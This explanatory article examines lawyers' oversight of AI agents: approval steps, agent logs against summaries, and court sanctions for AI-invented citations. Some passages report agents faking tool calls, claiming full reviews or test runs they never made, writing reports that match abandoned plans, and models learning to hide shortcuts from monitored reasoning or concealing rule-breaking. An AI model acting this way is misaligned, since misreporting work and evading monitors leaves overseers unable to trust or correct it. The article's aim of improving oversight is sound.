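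Mitchell and colleagues' remedies are meant to make the reviewer do that. Some interrupt her decision. The software could have her record her own view first, as in Agudo and colleagues' experiment, and ask her at important moments what she is assuming by approving or what evidence would change her mind. It could also wait until the agent finishes a logical unit of work, then show her the related changes together.

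Firms could require breaks, rotate reviewers and have people regularly do the underlying work without AI. They could also separate the reviewer from anyone who benefits when the work is approved, although a lawyer practising alone couldn't do this.

Managers could also watch for warning signs, such as a reviewer who takes less and less time while her approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the agent's output and giving a reviewer a break or more training if she misses them. This would measure attention during real work, which tests on closed cases can't do, but the firm would have to be certain it had removed every planted error before filing. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, an associate who knows she is being timed could leave each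 screen open for three minutes while she answers email.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for users to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. This is a good reason not to wait for people to adapt, but much of their evidence is recent self-reports, which can't show that people won't adapt.

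Mitchell and colleagues dispute the expectation that better-aligned agents will make human oversight unnecessary. They argue that training on people's preferences can't guarantee that outcome if the people giving the feedback have stopped looking closely, and that an agent serving users with conflicting needs will always make some mistakes. In legal work, even an agent that faithfully pursued a client's interests could rely on a database that was missing a court, and the lawyer would still have to answer for the motion.

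Better explanations and fuller logs would solve only part of the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the last objection, that the fault lies in the tools, and several of their remedies are changes to the software. But users rarely study every detail of an explanation, and the explanation may be wrong or anchor their judgment. An associate with two hours to review forty steps would also still have only two hours.

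## Do the displayed steps show enough to judge the work?

More time would help that associate only if she could find errors from what the screen showed her. NexLaw's glass box depends on the assumptions that the steps on the screen are the steps the agent took and that sound steps produce sound work. But an agent may report a search it never ran, or it may report every search accurately and still miss the document that decides the case.

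### Log, summary and reasoning

The trace an agent shows its user usually mixes three kinds of record. The log lists the agent's tool calls, such as the searches it ran and the files it opened, with their results. The summary is the agent's account of its work. The stated reasoning, often called the chain of thought, is text the model generates before it answers or acts.

| Record | Who produces it | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
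|---|---|---|---|
| Log | The software that runs the agent | That the agent ran a search or opened a file, and what came back | That the agent took the result into account, or that the database was complete |
| Summary | The agent | What the agent told the lawyer | That the work took place |
| Stated reasoning | The model | What the model wrote before it acted, which may include a doubt or a plan to break a rule | What actually led to the answer |

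The reports in NexLaw's example are summaries, which readers can easily mistake for logs. In one study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. According to the trace, the cart held three items. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser held only two.

A real log is better evidence, provided the agent can't write to it. After OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, the evaluator METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, according to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026).

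### How summaries depart from logs

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares agents' final reports with their logs in thousands of real coding sessions. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. A model that saw only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log, even though it had to name only the kinds of action, not their details.

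Some of this is unavoidable, since a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. Agents also abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps. More troublingly, the further they departed from the plan, the more the sequence of actions in the report resembled the plan rather than the log. A lawyer who approved a plan at the first gate could therefore be reassured by a report that matches it, even though the agent did something else. The finding comes from coding sessions and relies on a coarse measure, so it may not hold to the same degree in legal work.

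Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also checked 99 claims by hand, mostly ones that simple text matching couldn't settle, and found that the logs supported only 36. One agent reported that all tests passed, but its log showed only searches through the test files and no test run. Similarly, a legal agent could report that it had checked all authorities when it had only searched for their names.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend auditing summaries against raw logs. A firm that used a second model for this would need to test it first, because the model that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the logs didn't support. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can complete its task and still misdescribe what it saw along the way, so a good result doesn't show that the report is accurate.

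Users of AI agents complain more about false accounts of what the agent did than about invented sources, which worry lawyers most. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, 10.3% of failures involved a false account of the agent's actions and 0.8% a false account of its references. Complaints don't measure how often either problem occurs, and few of the users may have been lawyers.

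### Does the reasoning reveal what drove the answer?

A model produces its stated reasoning while it works, unlike a summary, but that reasoning can still leave out what influenced the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested this by adding hints to questions and checking, when a hint changed a model's answer, whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

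A hint in a legal file might be a note in which a partner favours one argument. An agent could adopt the argument because of the note, then give reasons drawn entirely from the cases. A lawyer reading those reasons would think the agent had chosen the argument because of its research.

Those models are now old, but training can still produce the same gap. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during the run. In a comparable run where the penalty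 no longer reached the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty had taught it to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning.

*why do models task game* reports that models often misrepresent their work without any planned deception in their reasoning. DeepSeek v4 Pro, for example, used rough calculations and excuses to reach the conclusion that it might have succeeded. A lawyer who searched that reasoning for dishonesty would find that the model seemed sincere.

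Even so, *CoT Monitoring* found that a model can be effective at catching another model's exploits by reading its reasoning, even when the monitor is the weaker model. Moderate pressure on the reasoning during training improved behaviour, but too much taught agents to hide their intentions while they continued to cheat. The paper therefore suggests that developers may have to avoid applying such pressure and accept some loss of performance.

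*Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a case that would have stayed hidden without access to the model's reasoning. Gemini 3 recognised in its reasoning that a rule applied and that it could comply by refusing. It broke the rule anyway and concealed this in its answer to the user. Google's figures also suggest that monitoring can still be useful, since the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end of the run.

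If the displayed reasoning shows the agent doubting a case or considering skipping a search, a lawyer has good reason to stop and check, but the absence of such passages is a much weaker reason to approve the work. Scanning all the reasoning for warning signs with software is a better use of it than asking a busy associate to read it at every approval step.

### Work that leaves no step

Even a fully accurate account of the model's reasoning covers only what the model considered. The reviewer gets no step to approve for a search the agent never ran, a document it never opened, or an adverse case it never found.

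Smyth and colleagues measured this in file review, the closest published task to searching a discovery record. They gave twelve models jobs such as auditing the code of a billing service or turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief. Every set of files was small enough for each model to take in at once. A file counted as covered if the agent saw at least one line that appeared only in that file.

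Agents still left at least one file completely unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report was misleading, even though the prompts had asked the agents to explain how they had scoped the review. About two-thirds of the misleading reports claimed a full review, and the rest didn't mention the unread files.

Leaving files unread led agents to miss defects. Agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when they had seen all the evidence of it, but only 1.8% of the time when they had not. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Requiring the main agent to share the work with other agents improved coverage, but most reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

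Smyth and colleagues built demanding tasks because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the problem, so a firm shouldn't expect the same rates on its own files. Several of the models also have newer versions now. But a lawyer still can't tell from a confidently worded report whether the review she received is incomplete.

### Three exhibits and a missing email

An agent can also mislead a lawyer without making a false statement. Suppose the lawyer in *Acme v. Globex* represents Acme, whose supplier broke its contract with Acme in May. Acme claims that Globex induced the breach. Under Illinois law, Acme must show a valid contract, Globex's knowledge of it, intentional and unjustified inducement, a breach caused by Globex's conduct, and damages.

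The agent searches the 3,000 documents in the discovery record for "Globex" and "supply agreement" and opens the 400 that contain either term. It then presents three exhibits: the contract, an email in which Globex's sales director discusses it, and Globex's offer, dated 20 April, to pay the supplier's costs of leaving Acme.

On 2 April, the supplier's owner emailed her bookkeeper that she would stop supplying Acme by the summer because it kept paying late. The email contains neither search term, so the agent never opened it.

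| Gate | What the lawyer sees | Why she approves |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | A search for evidence for and against each element | It is the right task |
| Evidence | Three exhibits with working links, and the line "Searches found no contrary evidence" | She opens all three exhibits, and they support the motion |
| Outline | An argument that the breach followed within weeks of Globex's offer | The dates are correct |
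| Draft | Accurate quotations and genuine, relevant cases | It follows the outline and reads well |

Each approval is reasonable given what the screen shows, and the line about contrary evidence is true. But Globex's lawyers have the same record and attach the email to their opposition. The judge denies the motion because a jury could find that the supplier would have left anyway.

Reading the outline and draft more closely wouldn't have helped, since the agent built both from the three exhibits. The lawyer's best chance was at the evidence gate, where she needed to see the two search terms and the number of unopened documents. She might then have asked for everything the supplier wrote about Acme in the two months before the breach. Nothing on the screen prompted her to ask for that, though a careful litigator might have done so anyway.

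### Small losses and long traces

The email was lost at a single point, the choice of search terms, but evidence can also disappear gradually. Suppose an agent filters the record by date, filters it again by search term, removes duplicates, ranks the remaining documents by relevance and summarises the top results. If each of these five stages keeps 90% of the important documents that reach it, only 59% survive all five (0.9⁵). A lawyer who might accept a 10% loss at any one stage wouldn't knowingly accept a motion that ignored about two-fifths of the important evidence.

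Wording can drift in the same way. The agent's notes might record that Globex's director "may have known" the contract was still in force. In the outline, this becomes "the evidence indicates that he knew", and in the draft, "Globex knew". Each change looks like ordinary editing to a reviewer comparing the new text with the last version she approved. She would notice the difference only by comparing the draft with the director's email, so the last gate should require her to check the draft against the documents as well as the approved outline.

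Jenkins and colleagues warn that a biased search result can shape an agent's later searches and decisions in ways that are hard to attribute to any one component. The approval log may then show a series of defensible decisions with no obvious point where the work went wrong.

Showing the lawyer everything would give them too much to read. A log with 100 words on each of the 400 documents the agent opened would be 40,000 words long and take more than two and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute. It still wouldn't cover the 2,600 documents the agent didn't open.

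On average, participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study liked the full trace least of the four displays they compared, but those who also ranked the displays for checking an answer put it first. A lawyer probably needs a short page followed by a searchable full log, so that she can find out in seconds which of the supplier's emails the agent opened.

### How much a source link proves

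Legal research tools link each statement to a case or document, which is meant to shorten the checking. Working from a legal database makes errors less common. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put more than 200 legal questions to commercial research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools gave false answers, or cited sources that didn't support them, between 17% and 33% of the time. GPT-4 without a legal database did so 43% of the time.

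The researchers ran those tests in 2024, and the products have changed since. In an October 2025 report by the benchmarking company Vals AI, four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall on legal research questions, while lawyers working without AI scored 69%. These results are a good argument for using the tools, but lawyers still need to check the answers. The products missed roughly a quarter of the available marks, and a lawyer can't tell from an overall score which of the answers she receives are wrong.

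A working link proves only that the source exists, so the lawyer still has to read the passage and look for later decisions herself. Liu and colleagues describe systems that check a source's jurisdiction and date before answering, which would catch some outdated or irrelevant authorities.

Links and citation checkers cover only the decisions cited in the draft, so they can't reveal a stronger adverse decision that the agent never found, or found and left out. In *Acme v. Globex*, all three exhibit links would have passed a citation check.

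### What a useful record would contain

The evidence gate in *Acme v. Globex* would have worked better with a single page like this in front of the full log.

| Entry | Where it comes from | What the lawyer would have seen |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Log | 3,000 documents in the record, 400 opened, and a list of any that failed to open |
| Searches | Log | Two search terms, with the number of results for each |
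| Contrary evidence | Log and agent | No separate search for other reasons the supplier might have left |
| Departures from the plan | Comparison of plan and log | The plan promised evidence against each element, but the agent ran no search designed to find it |
| Unchecked claims | Comparison of summary and log | "No contrary evidence" applies only to the 400 opened documents |
| Versions and settings | Vendor's software | The model used, its settings and the date of the run |

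For case law, the page would also need the vendor's details of which courts the database covered and how current it was.

The counts have to come from the log, because an agent that overstates its work will overstate them too. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) proposes a report format in which every positive statement cites the part of the raw trace that supports it. Claims about actions, such as opening a file, are fairly easy to support this way. Claims about results are harder, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any that no logged action verified. "No contrary evidence" would be marked unless the agent had searched for some.

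The page should also list what the agent looked for and couldn't find. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study valued the "specification" display for doing this, and complained that the other two displays conveyed "confidence in the result when there really wasn't any".

A firm can test whether a product's records are accurate before relying on them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest deliberately deleting a file and then asking an agent to summarise it, to see whether the agent reports that it can't. A firm could remove one important letter from a closed case, corrupt another, and check whether both show up on the page as missing or unreadable.

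The firm would also have to protect these logs. A log detailed enough to explain a failed motion contains the client's documents, the lawyer's strategy and the weak points of the case. Jenkins and colleagues recommend layered audit trails, with role-based access and retention rules for each kind of data. The firm could keep the full log on its own systems and send the vendor only the technical details of a fault, such as which files failed to open and the software version.

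## How courts and regulators treat lawyers who approved AI work

A firm that keeps these logs may want to show them to a judge or regulator. In decided cases, judges have given lawyers no visible credit for approval alone. They have asked who checked the work and how honestly the lawyers behaved once someone found the errors. The cases suggest that a log will help only if it provides evidence on those points.

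Nearly all of these cases concern false citations in court papers. The best known is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York lawyer relied on cases that ChatGPT had invented. When the judge ordered him to produce them, he submitted summaries written by ChatGPT, as England's High Court recounted in *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty in June 2023 and found that two lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because of their "false and misleading statements to the Court".

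### Changing "me" to "we"

The High Court's judgment covered two English cases. In *Ayinde*, a man wanted temporary housing from a London council. Sarah Forey, a pupil (trainee) barrister, wrote and signed his grounds of claim, which cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI for research, but later accepted that she might have used AI-generated summaries in search results without realising it. Haringey Law Centre had instructed her through a paralegal supervised by the solicitor Victor Amadigwe. The centre relied on its barristers and didn't check their citations.

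The council's solicitor wrote twice to say that nobody could find the cases. Forey drafted a reply that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors" and asked whether the paralegal or Amadigwe could review it. The paralegal forwarded it to Amadigwe, who told her to change "me" and "I" to "we" and then send it. She made the changes and sent it.

In the terms used for agents, this was an approval gate. Amadigwe had already received the council's warnings, but he corrected only the pronouns.

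The first judge ordered Forey and the law centre to pay £2,000 each. He also cut Forey's fee by £2,000 and disallowed £5,000 of the centre's fees, according to Legal Futures' *Judge condemns lawyers who produced “fake citations” to court*. On the documents he had, the paralegal appeared to have written the reply herself. He had not seen the internal emails because they were covered by legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients.

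By the later hearing, the High Court had those emails and the notes of the paralegal's calls. It found that she was "not at fault in any way", because she had repeatedly asked Forey for the cases and had referred every decision to someone senior. The same emails counted against Amadigwe, whom the court referred to the SRA over his inadequate response to the warnings. It also asked the SRA to consider how he had satisfied himself that Forey was competent to do the work.

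The court thought Forey had either deliberately cited fake cases or used AI and falsely denied it. Either would be contempt of court, but the judges decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and partly because those proceedings could not examine the people who had trained and supervised her. They referred her to the Bar Standards Board instead.

In the second case, *Al-Haroun*, a client claiming £89.4 million did the legal research with publicly available AI tools. His solicitor put the authorities he found into a witness statement without checking them. Of the 45 citations in the papers before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. One of the fake decisions was attributed to the judge who was reading the papers. Because she would know she had not written it, the High Court accepted that the solicitor had not meant to deceive her, but it still referred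 him to the SRA.

A barrister who had also seen the papers advised against making the application, but the solicitor's side said he hadn't pointed out that the citations were fake. The High Court didn't refer him, mainly because he hadn't put the material before a court. A lawyer who reads defective work and misses the defect can therefore avoid a referral if someone else decides to use the work.

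The judges held that the duty to check AI research also binds lawyers who rely on someone else's use of AI. They compared this to a lawyer's responsibility when relying on a trainee's work. They told the heads of firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures, and warned that courts would ask in future cases whether they had done so.

### Three lawyers, no check

*Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), in the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, involved a chain of approvals at Butler Snow, a large law firm defending a former head of Alabama's prison system. William Cranford drafted two motions and sent them to his supervisors. Matthew Reeves, a partner, added citations from ChatGPT without verifying them. Cranford read the additions for grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed both motions, which together contained five false citations.

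William Lunsford, who led the practice group, also had his name on both motions. He hadn't read the first. He scanned the second on a Sunday night and replied within about fifteen minutes that he had no changes.

Each lawyer had a reason to assume someone else had checked the citations. Cranford didn't usually verify citations that came from his supervisors. Lunsford knew Reeves had reviewed the motion and expected whoever added an authority to have confirmed it. Judge Anna Manasco found that "no attorney ensured" the motions were free from false statements.

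The judge publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. They also had to send her order to the clients, opponents and judges in all their pending cases. She thought fines had failed to deter other lawyers. She also refused to give them credit for the fact that genuine cases supported the same legal points, which she called "a stroke of pure luck".

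The judge released the firm without a sanction. Since June 2023, the firm had required written permission and full checks for this kind of research. After the errors came to light, it paid another firm to verify more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings, and that firm found no more fabrications. The judge considered Reeves's conduct worse because he had been "so extensively alerted" to the risk. An agent that displays "verify all citations" at every approval step could similarly protect the firm while making the lawyer's failure look worse.

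The type of motion also helped the firm. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer who presents a paper to the court to have made a reasonable inquiry first, and it ordinarily makes the firm jointly responsible for a violation. But Rule 11 doesn't apply to discovery motions like these. The judge therefore used the court's inherent power, which requires bad faith or something equivalent, and she found neither in the firm's own conduct. If the same errors had been in a motion to dismiss, the firm's policy might not have been enough to protect it.

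### Notes that reached the court

*Rodney v Gee’z Micro Bar & Pitstop* (2026), in the County Court at Dudley, arose from a small claim about the return of goods. A paralegal at AML Legal used electronic research tools, including one in the firm's case management software, to find and summarise authorities for an appeal. The supervising solicitor reviewed the summaries but didn't verify them. He said they were working notes that the firm had intended to check before filing, but they ended up in the bundle of documents for the judge.

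One note read, "Relevance: your client was a litigant in person". It was plainly addressed to a lawyer, so any careful reader should have realised that it didn't belong in a court document. The cited cases apparently all existed, so a tool that checked only for that might have passed them all, but some had the wrong citations and none supported the argument.

The solicitor took full responsibility, but the skeleton argument, a written outline of the appellant's case, ended with the name of the firm's director, who said she had neither written nor reviewed it. Both solicitors blamed a software template, an explanation the judge struggled to accept. He decided that contempt proceedings would be disproportionate because the errors came from "reckless disregard" for accuracy rather than an attempt to mislead, but he referred both solicitors and the firm to the SRA.

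Sullivan & Cromwell, a firm with far more resources, had a similar failure. On 18 April 2026, it apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for AI errors in an emergency motion, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026). The firm required its lawyers to complete two training modules on AI, told them to "trust nothing and verify everything", and had a separate process for reviewing citations. According to the firm's apology letter, quoted in Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us’* (2026), someone had not followed the AI policy, and the citation review then missed the false citations and other errors that were at least partly human. The firm listed about 40 corrections.

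The letter is Sullivan & Cromwell's own account, not a judge's finding, but it suggests that a second layer of review can fail even when a firm designed it to catch this kind of mistake. The firm's review took place but didn't work, whereas in the Alabama case nobody checked the new citations.

### Signer, drafter, supervisor and firm

The table compares how the courts treated people in different roles.

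| Role | English cases | *Johnson v. Dunn* |
|---|---|---|
| Used the AI tool | No action against the client in *Al-Haroun* or the paralegal in *Rodney* | Partner reprimanded, removed from the case and referred to the bar |
| Drafted or signed | Barrister in *Ayinde* ordered to pay £2,000 and referred; solicitor in *Al-Haroun* referred | Drafter, who also signed, treated the same as the partner |
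| Supervised | Solicitors in *Ayinde* and *Rodney* referred | Practice head treated the same as the partner |
| Passed on or received drafts | Paralegal in *Ayinde* cleared | Associate released |
| Firm | Law centre ordered to pay £2,000; AML Legal referred | Released |

Courts were more interested in who had vouched for a document than in who had used the AI tool, so they sometimes penalised lawyers who had not used it. Judge Manasco cited a Wyoming case in which the court fined lawyers for letting a colleague sign for them, although they had never received the motions to review and didn't know that anyone had used AI. In her own case, she released the associate, who had only received copies of the drafts, because nothing showed that he had authorised the use of his name.

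Limited knowledge or time sometimes reduces the penalty. A Delaware federal judge found three lawyers had broken professional rules, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Although he was formally accountable for the brief, the judge seems to have recognised that he had little chance to correct it.

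Lawyers can't rely on that leniency. Lunsford knew less than Reeves about where the citations came from but received the same penalty. His seniority counted against him, as did his admission that he didn't normally verify his team's filings or ask anyone else to do so. He also tried to avoid attending the hearing.

### What the database counts

These are only a few of many such cases. The researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about material that AI made up contained 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026, it contained 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill.

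The count tripled in under ten months, possibly in part because more people are using AI, opponents are looking harder for its mistakes, and judges are more willing to write about them. Nobody knows how many filings involved AI and caused no trouble, so the count can't give an error rate or show that lawyers' work got three times worse.

The count also includes many cases in which no lawyer was punished. Vaquill found that 885 of the American entries concerned people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the 587 recorded a professional sanction. Some entries are warnings, and a few concern judges or arbitrators who relied on invented cases themselves.

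The database also can't show whether approving every step works. It records the tool, the type of error and the outcome, but has no field for how anyone reviewed the work before filing. The tool is unidentified in about four-fifths of the American entries involving lawyers. The errors it records are mostly ones that an opponent or a judge can find by looking up a citation. The motion that failed because of a missing appeal court would probably never appear in the database, because all fourteen authorities it cited were real.

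### Would an approval record help?

None of these judges reduced a penalty because a lawyer had approved the work. The emails in *Johnson v. Dunn* documented approvals, and their timing showed that the practice head had paid little attention to one of them. The paralegal in *Ayinde* benefited because her records showed what she had asked for, whom she had told and who had decided, details that forty ticks in an approval log would not show.

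An approval log could hurt a lawyer who missed a visible error, because without the log the mistake might look merely careless. Suppose an agent's screen read "3 of 14 citations not found" and the associate clicked "approve". In England, contempt requires that the lawyer knew the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true, and negligence is not enough. The log would make it much harder for her to argue that she had no warning, though it would not settle what she believed. An American judge considering bad faith could draw a similar conclusion from the log.

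The cases don't show what would happen to a lawyer who checked carefully and still missed something obscure. False citations are so easy to check that lawyers who check them seldom appear in these judgments. Judge Manasco acknowledged that not every error is reckless, and Rule 11 requires only an inquiry that was reasonable in the circumstances. If the lawyer in the Friday example had recorded her own search for recent appellate decisions, that record would be good evidence of such an inquiry, and much stronger evidence than her three approvals.

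Using a record as a defence also has practical difficulties. Privilege normally belongs to the client, so a lawyer may need the client's agreement to show a judge the agent's log. The lawyer must also have kept the log. A senior colleague advised Forey to delete her list of cases and use a recognised search engine, and after deleting the list she could no longer show where the citations had come from. The High Court asked her regulator to look into the deletion.

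A log may be most useful after someone discovers an error. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, a June 2026 decision summarised by Vaquill, a federal appeals court told lawyers who learn of an error to alert the court and their opponents immediately and "disclose its source". A lawyer can do this quickly and accurately if she can use the log to trace a citation to a particular search. The court fined the lawyers in that case $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months, but said earlier disclosure and an apology might have led to lesser sanctions. Another appeals court made much the same point in *Fletcher v. Experian* in February.

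Quietly removing false citations is a bad way to correct them. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers deleted fake cases but kept the legal claims those cases were supposed to support. An Oregon judge called this a coverup, and the payments ordered in the case reached $110,204.38. The median payment was $3,000 across American entries that involved lawyers and a recorded payment.

### Certificates and disclosure

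Some courts want lawyers to confirm their checks before any problem arises. A 2026 change to one American state's court rules requires filings to verify that the cited authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Vaquill reports, however, that the appeals court in *Fletcher* had considered and rejected a circuit-wide certification rule for AI. In *Lnu*, the court imposed certification for two years, but only on the firm it was sanctioning.

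In England, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, has proposed that lawyers declare when AI has generated evidence they want a court to rely on. They would not have to declare its use for transcription or spell checking. The Law Society has called for clearer guidance on using AI to prepare court documents, as New Law Journal's *Guarding courts from the hazards of AI* reports.

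A judge learns very little about the quality of the work from a declaration that a lawyer used AI, especially as the tools become common. A certificate that she opened and checked every authority is more informative, and signing a false one would be a misstatement to the court in her own name. In *Rodney*, one of the defective documents included a signed statement that its facts were true, and the judge thought this made his criticism "all the more valid".

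But lawyers can sign certificates by habit, just as they approve steps by habit. A certificate also covers only what it states. The lawyer in the Friday example could have truthfully certified that her fourteen authorities existed and that she had cited them accurately, even though the motion omitted the decision that defeated it. To address that omission, the certificate would have to cover the search as well as the citations.

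### When the agent acts

These rulings all concern text that people put before a court, not actions an agent took without a person's decision, such as filing a document, sending an email or disclosing a secret. ACEDS discusses liability for such agents by applying the ordinary duties of competence and supervision, but cites no ruling about one, so the law here has to be inferred.

The Wyoming case is probably the closest analogy for an agent with a lawyer's filing password. The lawyers there never saw the motions, but they were at fault because they had let someone else sign for them. A lawyer who lets software file under her login has done something similar, and she would struggle to defend herself by arguing that the agent chose when to file. She would have a better defense if the firm had connected her account to the agent without telling her.

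The High Court also said that lawyers must check AI research "before using it in the course of their professional work", such as advising a client or addressing a court. A lawyer can't do that if an agent sends the advice before anyone reads it. This supports pausing the agent for a lawyer's review before it emails a client or files a motion. It doesn't imply that the lawyer must separately approve the plan, the search and the outline, provided that her final check is good enough.

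The citation cases offer less guidance on an agent's other actions. If an agent grants the other side an extension by email, there may be no false statement or signed court filing on which to base a sanction. ACEDS gives the example of an agent that misapplies a filter and leaves relevant documents out of discovery in several cases before anyone notices. It would be hard to tell whether the fault lay in the agent's settings, the lawyers' supervision or a goal that was too broad. A regulator would probably ask whether the firm had tested the filter and sampled the excluded documents. The firm could not prove either with an approval log that showed only the documents the agent had kept.

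### Recovering from the vendor

In the reported outcomes, no client or lawyer recovered money from an AI vendor. The courts dealt with the lawyers, whichever product they had used. In *United States v. Farris*, an April 2026 appeal, counsel admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, a research tool sold to lawyers. Choosing a reputable product did not remove the duty to check its output. According to Vaquill, the court said that the risk of errors remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

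Sanctions generally do not compensate the lawyer's own client. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that in a New York case terminated as a sanction, the judge ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI. A client who loses a case this way would normally have to sue the lawyer separately for negligence.

English law is similar. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, consulted on liability for AI in January 2026. It expected most negligence claims for economic harm to involve either professional negligence or false statements made by AI, according to a passage quoted in *LawTech, Tech Law and What's Next* (McClory, 2026). If a law firm's client had such a claim, it would usually be against the firm for professional negligence.

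The firm could try to recover its loss from the vendor, but a false citation is a poor basis for that claim. The vendor could reply, as judges have repeatedly told lawyers, that a simple check would have exposed the mistake, and its contract probably requires that check. The firm would have a better case if the vendor had known that a court was missing from the database and the product had still reported a complete search, but it would still have to overcome the contract's limits on liability.

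ACEDS treats greater liability for AI providers as an open question. It reports that some firms are negotiating for audit rights, better tools for tracing errors and shared responsibility. Some malpractice insurers are excluding or limiting cover for more autonomous uses of AI, and others warn that relying on AI without verification could affect cover. A firm that gives an agent more freedom should therefore first check whether its insurer would still cover the agent's mistakes.
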